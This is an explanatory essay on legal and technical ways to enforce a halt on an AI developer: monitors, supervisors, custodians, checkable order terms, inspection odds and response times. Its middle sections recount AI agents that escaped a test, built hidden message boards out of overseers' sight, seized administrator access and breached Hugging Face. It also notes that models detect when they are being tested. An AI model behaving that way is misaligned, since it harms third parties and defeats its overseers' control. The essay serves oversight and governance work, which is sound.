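# Monitors and embedded supervisors as an alternative to government takeover for keeping an AI developer halted

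## Who holds control under a monitor, a resident supervisor and a custodian

In AI governance, a halt is a binding order or agreement that requires an AI developer to stop specified work until someone with the authority to do so allows it to resume. The work might be large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) or research that AI systems carry out themselves. On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The judge may refuse, but if a judge did grant such an order, the companies would still have their chips, their researchers and their reasons for building the next model, so someone would have to make sure that they had stopped.

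The government could take over the company and put its own person in charge, or it could leave the managers in place and put outsiders inside the company to check on them. Both approaches have a long history in American law, in banking, nuclear power and corporate crime, and at least one AI company has had a voluntary version of the second since the autumn of 2026. Most of these outsiders, whatever their titles, fill one of four roles.

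### The four roles

A monitor is an independent outsider who, under a settlement or court order, checks a firm's compliance and reports on it but does not run the firm. For *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess (2009) interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants and found the same basic structure under several names. The firm hires the monitor at its own expense, usually for 18 to 36 months, and the monitor reviews the firm's reforms and reports to the government on their progress. Ford and Hess counted at least 44 monitorships imposed by the US Department of Justice, nearly all of them since 2003.

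Monitors have wide access to a company but very little authority over it. Under the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with Volkswagen, the carmaker that cheated US emissions tests, the company had to open its documents, facilities and staff to the monitor, except for legally privileged material. The monitor could recommend changes. If Volkswagen objected to one and could not reach agreement with the monitor, the matter went to prosecutors, and Volkswagen did not have to make the change while they considered it.

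A resident supervisor is a government official who works at a firm permanently under a statute, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing first. Bank examiners and the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants are the standard examples. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of information-gathering powers and significant discretion, and argues that leading AI developers warrant it because no other form of regulation would be adequate.

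An embedded evaluator is a member of an independent organisation who has employee-like access inside an AI company, so far with the company's consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed the arrangement for the whole industry and immediately committed Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to it. The evaluators are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei named METR, which tests AI systems, as a possible supplier of evaluators and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the work had begun and that legislation should require it. Both essays argue for slower development, and the second calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, so the role was not designed to keep a company halted.

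A custodian is a conservator or receiver who takes over the powers of the firm's managers and directors. Courts appoint receivers, while conservators are more often appointed by a regulator acting under a statute. Both are also used outside insolvency, though people tend to associate them with it. Ford and Hess trace how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has obtained court-ordered receivers since at least the 1960s, at first to keep managers from wasting or taking a company's assets and later to make sure the company obeyed securities law. Some of those companies were solvent and still trading.

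| | Monitor | Resident supervisor | Embedded evaluator | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Prosecutors, usually from the firm's own list of candidates, or a court | A government agency | The company, by agreement with an independent organisation | A court, or a regulator with statutory power |
| Who pays | The firm | The agency, often from fees on the firms it supervises | Depends on the agreement | Usually the firm, out of its assets |
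| What they see | Documents, sites and staff within the mandate, except privileged material | Almost any record they ask for, and internal meetings | Roughly what an employee sees, as far as the company agrees | Everything the firm has |
| What they can forbid | Nothing directly; they recommend and report | Little in person; the agency behind them can issue orders and penalties | Nothing; they report | Anything the managers could have forbidden |
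| Who can dismiss them | The government or the court | The agency | The company, by ending the arrangement | The court or regulator that appointed them |
| Who gives orders to staff | The firm's managers | The firm's managers | The firm's managers | The custodian |

The last row matters most for a halt. Three of the four outsiders depend on the firm's managers to carry out the stop, and those three normally lack stop authority, the power to block a specified action without first persuading the firm or a court.

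These entries describe the common case, but outsiders with the same title can have different powers. According to Ford and Hess, some of the trustees whom courts placed in mob-controlled labour unions had the full powers of union officers and could negotiate contracts and call strikes, while others could not even remove corrupt members. Some SEC settlements created an intermediate arrangement, in which the court put independent directors on the board and shareholders typically could not vote them out for a fixed period. A court could also try to write an order that gives a monitor the authority to stop training runs, which would fall somewhere between the first and last columns.

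A firm cannot dismiss its monitor, but the government can lose interest and end the monitorship early, which the row on dismissal does not show. Prosecutors kept the right to end Volkswagen's monitorship early if they alone judged that it was no longer needed. Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* (2025) covers several monitorships that ended early under an administration that favoured lighter enforcement. A halt that has to outlast a change of government would need an arrangement that a new administration could not end so easily.

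### Presence and continuous supervision

AI governance researcher Michael Bennett thinks the physical presence of resident supervisors gets too much attention. In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett attributes the effectiveness of such arrangements to three other features. Supervision means the right to demand information, with discretion over what to demand and how to respond. It is continuous when information flows all the time, through daily and weekly reports, automated data feeds, unscheduled inquiries and regular meetings, rather than only at an annual inspection. It is dedicated when particular staff stay with a particular company long enough to learn how it works. In 2014, for example, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

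Where those people work is then a practical matter. Nuclear inspectors keep offices at the plant because they need to watch the physical process. Bank supervisors can do almost all their work remotely, though one of the main US regulators tends to station staff permanently in bank offices, while the British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI supervision to resemble bank supervision, except that supervisors should closely examine a model's internals on the company's premises, so that no copy of the model has to leave the building.

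This seems mostly right for a halt. A training run happens in a data centre that may be hundreds of miles from the researchers, and an inspector at headquarters would learn of it from usage records that a colleague could read equally well from another city. Being on site does allow a supervisor to notice things nobody writes down. Bennett concedes that bankers barred from using private messaging for work can still talk quietly in person, and a supervisor who eats in the company canteen has some chance of noticing that a supposedly idle team is very busy.

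Dedicated continuous supervision is expensive, and Bennett thinks it makes sense only where accidents would do great damage and there are few firms. AI meets at least the second condition, since Bennett counts three to six US companies at the frontier. Bennett also insists that supervisors need a threat of punishment behind them, or they become "mere well-informed spectators" to a disaster. Embedded evaluators are now close to that position, because they can report what they find but the company decides what to do about it.

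### The legal instruments

A firm usually gets a monitor through one of four kinds of settlement. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges against a firm but suspend them while the firm meets conditions such as paying a penalty, improving its controls and hiring a monitor. Prosecutors drop the charges if the firm meets the conditions, and can go ahead with the case if it doesn't.

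A non-prosecution agreement works in much the same way, except that prosecutors do not file the charges. There is normally no case for a judge to oversee, so the agreement is a contract between the firm and the prosecutors.

A plea agreement ends in a conviction. The firm admits the offence and agrees with prosecutors on a sentence to propose to the court. The monitor is one of the terms of the deal, which the judge accepts or rejects.

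A consent decree is a settlement, usually of a civil lawsuit, that a judge enters as a court order. Anyone who breaches it is disobeying the court as well as breaking an agreement, and the judge can punish the breach as contempt. Ford and Hess trace the corporate monitor partly to consent decrees in lawsuits over schools, prisons and police departments, where courts appointed outsiders to oversee the agreed reforms. Some of these outsiders could only report back, while others could decide disputes themselves.

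The two best-known monitorships were set up through the heavier legal instruments, plea agreements and consent decrees. Siemens, the German engineering group, accepted a monitor for up to four years as part of its guilty plea to charges under US anti-bribery law, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Siemens Aktiengesellschaft* (2008). Volkswagen's monitor under its plea agreement, Larry Thompson, also served as compliance auditor under two consent decrees, one federal and one Californian, according to the company's *Independent monitor*.

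All four instruments normally begin with an accusation that the firm broke the law. A developer whose next model merely looks dangerous may not have broken any law, so it is harder to find a legal basis for a halt than for an ordinary monitorship.

### Reforming a firm and halting it

The larger difficulty is that monitors normally come in after a scandal to help a firm behave better while it carries on trading. Root Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, describes their task as overseeing remediation after wrongdoing, as opposed to preventing misconduct in the abstract. The Justice Department's current policy has the same aim. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, gives a monitorship the single goal of an effective compliance programme suited to the firm's risks, and tells prosecutors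 to keep interference with the business to a minimum. A halt, by contrast, is meant to interfere with the business by stopping certain work entirely.

A halt needs more complete checking than a reform programme does. The Volkswagen agreement directed the monitor to concentrate on the main risks, did not expect the monitor to review every business line, and allowed reliance on the company's own audits where the monitor trusted them. That is sensible for reform, because a monitor can judge fairly well how a compliance programme works from a good sample of sites, and a few missed infractions will not change the verdict much. Under a halt, the one data centre that nobody visited may be where the training run is. Bank supervision has a milder form of this problem. According to Bennett, supervisors look first at how a firm manages its risks and examine the underlying data only on important questions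 or when something looks wrong. Supervisors of a halt would need to start with the data.

It also changes the timing. Volkswagen's monitor had up to 120 days from appointment to begin the first review and another 150 to report on it, after which the company had 150 days to adopt the recommendations. The company therefore had up to 420 days to make the first round of changes, and longer for any it contested. A developer could start and finish a large training run in much less time than that.

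A reform monitorship works towards certification, the monitor's formal finding that the firm has met the standard set for it. A halt has no comparable endpoint, because a developer that had complied fully for three years could still begin a forbidden training run the next day. That run would probably be larger than before, because chips will have improved.

In one respect, though, the halt monitor has the easier task. Honest people will differ on whether a company's culture has really changed, but whether a computation above a certain size took place is a question of fact. Chip logs and power consumption can supply much of the evidence, as long as the order is clear enough about what it forbids.

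### The case for monitoring and the case for takeover

Under monitoring, the engineers who understand the systems keep working under managers they know, the shareholders keep their company, and existing products can keep running for the people who depend on them. A takeover puts much of this at risk. Ford and Hess report that receivers struggled to run solvent companies entrepreneurially because, as officers of the court, they had duties to the assets in their care. They also report that a receiver's mere presence damaged a company's reputation with investors and customers.

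Monitoring is also easier to agree to than a takeover, and an agreed halt can begin without years of litigation. But companies accepted special counsel and advisers from the SEC because the alternative was a receiver. An AI developer that saw no prospect of a takeover might be much less willing to accept a monitor.

The argument for takeover is that a monitor leaves in charge the people who most want to resume. They may own shares whose value depends on the next model, or believe that a less careful rival will build it if they do not. They also control much of what the monitor sees. Bennett admits that even large supervisory teams rely on the firm to sort and select its information. A custodian removes those people from command and can order the machines off without asking anyone. That should shorten the response time, from the start of a violation until it is stopped, mainly by making it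 faster to decide what to do and enforce the decision. To notice and understand a violation, a custodian without technical staff depends on the company's engineers as much as any monitor does.

A custodian with an ordinary mandate could have good professional reasons to start training again. A receiver's traditional duty is to preserve the value of the business, and a large part of an AI developer's value lies in the models it has yet to build. The order appointing the custodian would therefore have to explicitly put the halt above the value of the company.

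## Writing a halt order that an outsider can check

A monitor and a custodian would both have to apply the wording of the halt order, and neither could tell from "stop frontier development" exactly which work is banned. An engineer might retrain a released model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, or a researcher might ask last year's model for faster ways to train next year's. Either might count as frontier development, and the company's lawyers could dispute both cases.

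Voluntary pauses have the same problem. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused some of its training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold while smaller-scale training and tests continued. The pause may have been sensible, but OpenAI's account gives no figure for "smaller", so an outsider could not have checked whether the company was keeping to it.

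### Terms for four kinds of work

The most detailed checkable terms so far come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. A court order against one company can borrow the treaty's definitions. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) adds restrictions that inspectors inside a company could enforce. The table adapts both to a single developer. In it, "post-training" means any further training of a model after its main training run, and an "agent" is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.

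| Work | Banned | Still allowed | Record that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Training a new model above a fixed amount of computation | Very small runs; medium runs with written approval | Computing-job logs, power use, training code and data |
| Post-training | Further training above a lower limit, or aimed at stronger general abilities | Safety training and narrow scientific uses | Training data; test scores before and after |
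| AI-run research | Agents developing better training methods or launching training runs | Agents doing safety research or routine engineering, for limited periods | Agents' activity logs, code changes, the largest computing jobs |
| Internal use of existing models | Using any model to help with banned work | Serving customers, security, office work, safety tests | Prompts and outputs; the share of computing that goes to internal users |

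**Large training runs.** Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. They would rather limit what a model can do, but they use FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴.

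The lower figure was set partly to spare hobbyists. A court order against a single company would not affect them, so a judge could require approval for nearly everything.

Before a training run starts, the company must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation, and inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. They can also ask for copies of the model while it trains. Prior approval is probably the most useful term for a halt, because any unapproved run is a breach whatever its purpose, and the monitor does not have to argue about what "frontier" means.

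A fixed limit on computation becomes less strict over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a training run at the limit two years into the halt could reach a level that required nine times as much computation when the halt began. Their draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the member governments must confirm the change after thirty days. A halt order could give the monitor a similar power, subject to the judge's oversight.

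The draft treaty caps **post-training** at 10²³ FLOP and applies the cap to all further training of existing models. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to the training's purpose, since developers use much the same methods to make a model safer as to make it a better programmer. Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors look at which abilities the training data targets and measure how much the model improves. In a note to the version in the magazine AI Frontiers, they add that safety training could go ahead if it brings no large increase in capabilities.

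The order should also define "large" with a number. It should name the tests and the permitted gain in advance, since a company and its monitor are unlikely to agree on them after a promising result appears. Even then, the scores are available only after the improved model exists. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also warns that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and treats test scores as a reason to investigate further, never as proof. The cap on computation therefore has to stay as a backstop.

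Choussat and Khoja regard AI-run research as the most dangerous route, because AI systems that design their successors could soon outpace the people overseeing them. Their inspectors would first check whether the jobs that use the most computing are research into stronger capabilities. They would also limit how long agents may work alone, and bar agents from starting training runs or approving the release of a model.

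Monitors can tell from a log how long an agent ran and who launched a job, but deciding whether a piece of code counts as capabilities research takes judgement. The draft treaty restricts methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, exempts applications such as medical diagnosis, and has a standing office rule on doubtful cases. A halted company would need such rulings within days, because otherwise its researchers would either drop harmless work or make the rulings themselves.

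**Internal use of existing models.** This is the hardest term to write because the same model that serves customers can also help design its replacement. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they could largely set this problem aside because models did not obviously seem able to speed up research very much. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. An order that covered only training would therefore let the company spend the halt doing everything to prepare the next model except training it.

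Inspectors could use software to scan prompts and outputs for banned work, and could track the share of computing that goes to internal users. If that share doubled during a halt, the company should have to explain why.

The exemption for safety tests needs conditions. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran to decide what safeguards its models needed. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A ban on new products would not have covered it, and the draft treaty expressly allows exemptions for safety evaluations. An exempt test should at least have a named model, a closed environment and someone watching who can end it. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools, and the same requirement would be a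 reasonable minimum for exempt tests.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, designed a scheme called Whole-Lab Inspection to let the United States and China check each other's companies, but they think a government could quickly introduce it at home first. Inspectors would get read-only access to a company's communications, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry, the automatic records of what its chips are doing. They would also work in the company's offices and data centres, where they could question staff and examine equipment. They would see roughly what the company's head of information security sees, but could not operate anything.

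Monitoring is attractive because most of the tools for it already exist. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs. Giving inspectors access might require little more than new permissions. AI systems could then read the mass of records and pass anything suspicious to a person.

Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre is fit only for inference, which means running finished models. Scher and colleagues explain that slower network cables effectively rule out training, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. This suits a halt well because customers keep their service and inspectors can check a physical object.

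Choussat and Khoja think that spotting banned training or research "may be largely trivial" for inspectors with this access. They argue from the records companies keep and from a comparison with banks and nuclear plants. Their argument is weaker for research but convincing for large training runs, because such a run occupies thousands of chips and leaves traces in job logs, electricity use and staff messages.

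Scher's paper catalogues 28 ways of verifying restrictions on AI research and finds that the difficulty of verification depends heavily on what the order forbids. Large-scale experiments are relatively easy to detect, and researchers often need them because many methods that work in small experiments fail in big ones. A ban on all new training is also easier to check than a ban on particular kinds of research. Software can try to tell training from inference by power draw and memory use, but most realistic definitions of forbidden research would not correspond so neatly to hardware measurements.

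Small experiments and improvements to training data are much harder to catch. Data improvements can strengthen a model without any new method, and they would be hard even to define in an order. Inference is also a hard case. Many companies already scan their customers' use of models for forbidden purposes, and Scher sees little difficulty in adding AI research to the list. It is much harder to prove to an outsider that the scanning covers everything. Automated code review raises a similar worry, because someone has to confirm that the right review happens every time and that the AI doing it is competent and honest.

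The methods also differ in how soon they could be used. Whistleblower channels and interviews could begin almost at once. So could signed statements from several employees in different divisions that no banned work is under way, though Scher thinks these would do little against a highly competent adversary. Reliable checks on what chips are doing still need significant research. Requiring a company to keep records and produce them on request would be easier to introduce than full-time auditors, but would give weaker evidence.

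Some of Scher's pessimism applies less to a halted American developer. The paper also covers secret government projects and rogue academics, whereas a company under a court order has known offices, known staff and a great deal to lose. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Still, such a company employs some of the most capable AI researchers in the world. An order should therefore rely as much as possible on facts that inspectors can check in a log, such as who approved a run and how long an agent worked, and require them to judge the purpose of research only where necessary.

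### How often inspectors need to look

A simple calculation shows how much the frequency of inspection matters. Suppose inspectors visit every T days, and the company begins a banned run of L days at a random moment, where L is no longer than T. The chance that a visit falls during the run is L/T. If an inspector who visits during the run has a chance d of recognising it, then:

chance of catching the run in progress = d × L/T

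If inspectors visit every 90 days, a run lasts 10 days, and inspectors have an 80% chance of recognizing the run if they visit during it, their chance of catching it is 0.8 × 10/90, or about 9%. These inputs, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative and do not come from any measured inspection regime. The chance is low mainly because most runs would start and finish between visits.

Now suppose that less perceptive inspectors watch continuously, with only a 20% chance each day of recognising the run. They miss it altogether only if they miss it ten days in a row:

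chance of catching the run in progress = 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%

Continuous observers would match the quarterly visitors if they had just under a 1% chance of detecting a violation each day. They can work off site as long as they receive the records every day.

The second formula overstates the advantage of continuous observation because it treats each day as an independent chance to catch the run. An inspector who misreads a computing job on Monday because its label looks innocent will probably misread it on Tuesday too. If the same mistake lasts all ten days, the chance of catching the run stays close to 20%. Rotating inspectors, or having a second team read the same logs separately, would help restore the advantage.

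A large cluster could reach the limit before an observer noticed. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their sixteen chips, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day. An observer with a 20% chance each day of noticing the run would then have about one chance in four or five of noticing it before it was over. No realistic schedule of human observation fixes this, which is another reason to require advance approval for large jobs and to have the computing system refuse any that lack it.

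Monitors who visit quarterly are more useful if it is enough to catch a training run after it ends. With complete logs, they can find a run that ended weeks ago, and a judge can punish the company and order it to delete the model. But by then the company may have been using the model for two months.

### From the first sign to the stop

Recognising a breach is only part of the response time, because someone has to notice that something is happening, understand what it is, decide to stop it and then get it stopped. OpenAI's incident gives unusually precise dates for all four steps. The incident was not a breach of a halt, and its dates describe a recurring kind of behaviour, because the events of May and July happened in different training runs and tests.

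According to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, an agent in a training run left a note on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in an internal software store that OpenAI had never intended as a message board. Around 26 May, two weeks later, an internal team noticed an agent using the store this way, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

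Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board. The agents built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

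The decision then came quickly, and OpenAI stopped the active tests at about the same time. Enforcing the decision took nine days, even though the company wanted to stop and owned all the machines. OpenAI had shut down all known work involving that family of models by 23 July and ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

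The first note and the last shutdown were 78 days apart, and about 55 of those days were spent understanding the problem. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) also put the gap between the first signs and their proper assessment at about two months. They warn against treating this as a general rule, but argue that companies should record the interval. They also want companies to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The supervisor would measure both times, because a company that measures itself can skew the numbers. For the same reason, a halt monitor should time the response to breaches.

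These dates somewhat weaken the case for a custodian, because most of the delay came before there was anything for a custodian to decide or enforce. The on-call staff had evidence of the message board on 27 June and saw no need to stop the test. A custodian relying on their advice would probably have let it run too. An inspector who could read both the May observations and the July incident file might have connected them sooner, although OpenAI's own staff had access to the same material and did not.

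OpenAI has since changed its policy so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, although it improved that monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

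A halt order could copy the 30-minute rule. If the company could not match a computing job above the limit to an approval, the job would pause until it could, and the monitor would not first have to prove a breach. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let an outside supervisor stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Because the list is short, the supervisor could enforce a halt without running the company. They also consider a stop only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Given OpenAI's nine days, a monitor would be wise to order a practice shutdown in the first week and time it.

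### Undeclared sites and outside computing

All of this depends on the inspectors knowing where the computing happens. The draft treaty requires a register of chip clusters with their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Governments get 120 days to compile it, must update it every 90 days and must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. One company should be able to produce such a list in a week or two. The order should also cover chips that the company rents, so the monitor should receive the company's cloud contracts and invoices, and usage records from the cloud providers. To check the list, Choussat and Khoja suggest comparing it with chipmakers' sales records, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for large sites missing from it.

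A custodian has a modest advantage here because it can cancel a rental contract that a monitor could only report. Neither has authority over a site that belongs to someone else, and neither will know about a site missing from the company's records. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

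Those small sites matter because research can need very little equipment. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and expects it to grow as AI systems take over research, since a hidden project would then need chips but hardly any people. Turning the results into a frontier model would still take a large cluster, where inspectors reviewing the training code could look for undeclared methods.

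The best source of information about unregistered sites is probably someone who works at one. Scher points to the SEC's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A halt order could set up a similar reward and protect employees who come forward, whether they report to a monitor or a custodian.

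## Choosing the legal basis and appointing the monitor

A halt order that is clear enough to check can still be useless if nobody has the legal power to impose it or to send an outsider into the company. American law provides four main ways to get that power. Prosecutors can settle a criminal case, a government agency can settle a civil one through a consent decree, a judge can appoint a special master (an outsider who does part of the court's work), or a legislature can pass a statute.

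| | Criminal settlement | Consent decree | Special master | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has to come first | Evidence of a crime, and the firm's agreement | A lawsuit with a real legal claim, and the firm's agreement | A lawsuit; without the firm's consent, usually a judgment to enforce | A majority in the legislature |
| Time until a monitor starts | Often years of investigation, then about three months | Months with a willing firm | Weeks after a judgment, which can take years | However long the bill takes, plus any delay written into it |
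| How long it lasts | Usually about three years | As long as the decree provides; the judge can change it | Until the judge ends it | Until repeal |
| What a breach triggers | Prosecution, or a new sentence | Contempt of court | A report to the judge, then contempt | The penalties and orders in the statute |

### Criminal settlements

Prosecutors can't negotiate a settlement without a crime to charge, and building a case commonly takes years. Even in the Volkswagen case, which moved quickly, about 18 months passed between US regulators' public accusation in September 2015 and the company's guilty plea in March 2017.

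Prosecutors would probably find it hard to charge an AI developer over a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. Companies are liable for crimes their employees commit at work, but it is far from clear that an AI model counts as an employee. Prosecutors would have an easier case if a developer had lied to investors about safety. They would have nothing to charge if a developer had been careful and honest but was about to build something dangerous.

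A company can refuse to settle even if it is guilty. Prosecutors then have to win at trial before a judge can make a monitor a condition of probation. Federal probation for a felony lasts at most five years.

A deferred prosecution agreement carries a strong threat, because prosecutors normally decide for themselves whether the firm has broken the agreement and can use the firm's own admissions against it in court. But nothing in the process shuts down a cluster. The trial would be about the old offence, and it might start a year after the forbidden training run had finished.

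### Consent decrees

If the company agrees to the terms, the government does not have to prove its claims in a civil case, but it does need a genuine lawsuit. In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a consent decree must resolve a dispute within the jurisdiction of the court that enters it, stay within the general scope of the case, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint. Within those limits, the parties can agree to more than the judge could have ordered after a trial.

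Settlements are especially useful for securing a halt because a company can agree to terms that a court might not order. Suppose a developer made false public claims about how well it controlled its models. A judge would be unlikely to ban large training runs as a remedy for deceptive advertising, but the company could agree to stop them to settle the case.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, already makes similar long agreements. Its 20-year settlement with Facebook in 2019 required an independent assessor of the company's privacy programme. The Commission had accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order, so a long term does not guarantee that anyone will catch a breach early.

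The main advantage of a consent decree is that a judge can enforce it through contempt, fining the company every day until it complies, without a new trial or a jury. But the government must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, and judges traditionally decline to find contempt where there is fair doubt about whether the order covered the conduct. A vague definition of "large training run" would therefore make contempt harder to establish.

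A developer might sign a decree because it fears a worse outcome, such as a takeover or a ruinous lawsuit. It might also be willing to stop if its rivals stopped too. But a decree binds only the company that signs it, its staff, and anyone knowingly helping it, so a developer asked to stop alone has a good reason to refuse. The government could partly solve this by offering the same terms to several companies and starting the halt when the last of them signs.

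### Special masters

Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge appoint a master for duties that the parties accept. Without their consent, the judge can appoint one to handle matters before or after trial that no available judge could handle effectively and on time. A master can also hear evidence and recommend findings on issues that a jury will not decide, but only in exceptional conditions or to make difficult calculations.

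The rule suits a halt that a court has already ordered well. The judge must first hear the parties, then issue an order that sets out the master's duties, the records the master must keep and the terms on which the master may talk to one side alone. Masters can compel evidence and impose some lesser penalties, but they can only recommend contempt. The judge normally makes a fresh decision on any factual finding that a party disputes.

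A judge has weaker authority to appoint a monitor before deciding the case. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), a dispute over the federal government's management of money held for Native Americans, an appeals court in Washington ruled that a judge could not give a monitor a wide-ranging investigative role over the Interior Department's objection. The same court had earlier stopped a judge from handing central questions in a Microsoft case to a law professor. In the e-books antitrust case, a judge imposed a monitor on Apple over its objections, but only after finding at trial that Apple had broken the law.

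So a court can appoint a special master without the developer's consent, but the plaintiffs must first win the case, or at least persuade the judge to grant a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before trial). They still need a law that the developer is probably breaking.

### Statutes

Only a statute can impose a monitor on a company that has neither committed an offence nor consented. Legislators can decide that training a very large model is dangerous enough to need permission, as they did with running a nuclear plant, and can station inspectors at every company that does it. The supervision lasts until they repeal the statute, which can also set penalties and create the power to order a halt.

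A statute aimed at one named company invites the objection that Congress is punishing the company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Inspections without a warrant could also be challenged as unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four industries as regulated closely enough to allow such inspections. These included mining and firearms dealing, but not AI development. A careful drafter would cover every developer above a size limit and let a company appeal quickly to a neutral judge before it has to open its records.

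### Who picks the monitor, who pays and who can remove them

In criminal cases, the company nominates candidates for monitor. Under the procedure that Galeotti set for the Justice Department's Criminal Division in May 2025, it proposes three to five people about 20 business days after signing and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them all and recommend one to a standing committee. The choice then goes to the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, for approval. If the company keeps proposing unsuitable people, prosecutors can draw up their own list.

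The target for the whole process is 60 business days, or about twelve weeks. That is reasonable for a bribery case in which the misconduct ended years ago, but a halted developer with a large cluster could pass its training limit in about a day. The government would therefore have to choose its monitor before the halt begins, perhaps from a standing list of people it has already checked for conflicts of interest.

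The company pays, but Galeotti gives prosecutors tight control of the bill. Each settlement must cap the monitor's hourly rate. The monitor submits a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, updates it before each phase, and needs written approval to exceed it. These rules protect companies from open-ended fees, but they would suit a halt poorly, because a monitor who hears about an undeclared data centre should not have to wait for a revised budget before sending someone to look. A deposit from the company, held by the court and large enough to cover some unexpected expenses, would easily fix this.

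Under the independence rules, a candidate must not have worked for the company in the previous two years or have any interest in it, and the company must promise not to employ the monitor for at least two years after the job ends. A two-year hiring ban seems short in AI, because a monitor with the right skills could reasonably expect a very high salary from the company afterwards.

The settlement must also describe how to replace a monitor, and the replacement goes through the same selection process. The company cannot dismiss a monitor on its own. A court-appointed master has similar protection, since the judge sets the master's pay and decides which party pays it.

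### Justice Department policy since 2008

The current rules for appointing monitors came from a dispute over patronage. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general and Christie's former boss, to monitor a maker of artificial joints. The expected fees were tens of millions of dollars. In March 2008 Craig Morford, the acting Deputy Attorney General, responded with a memo that required a committee to review candidates and the Deputy Attorney General to approve the choice. He also told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits against its cost and its effect on the company's operations.

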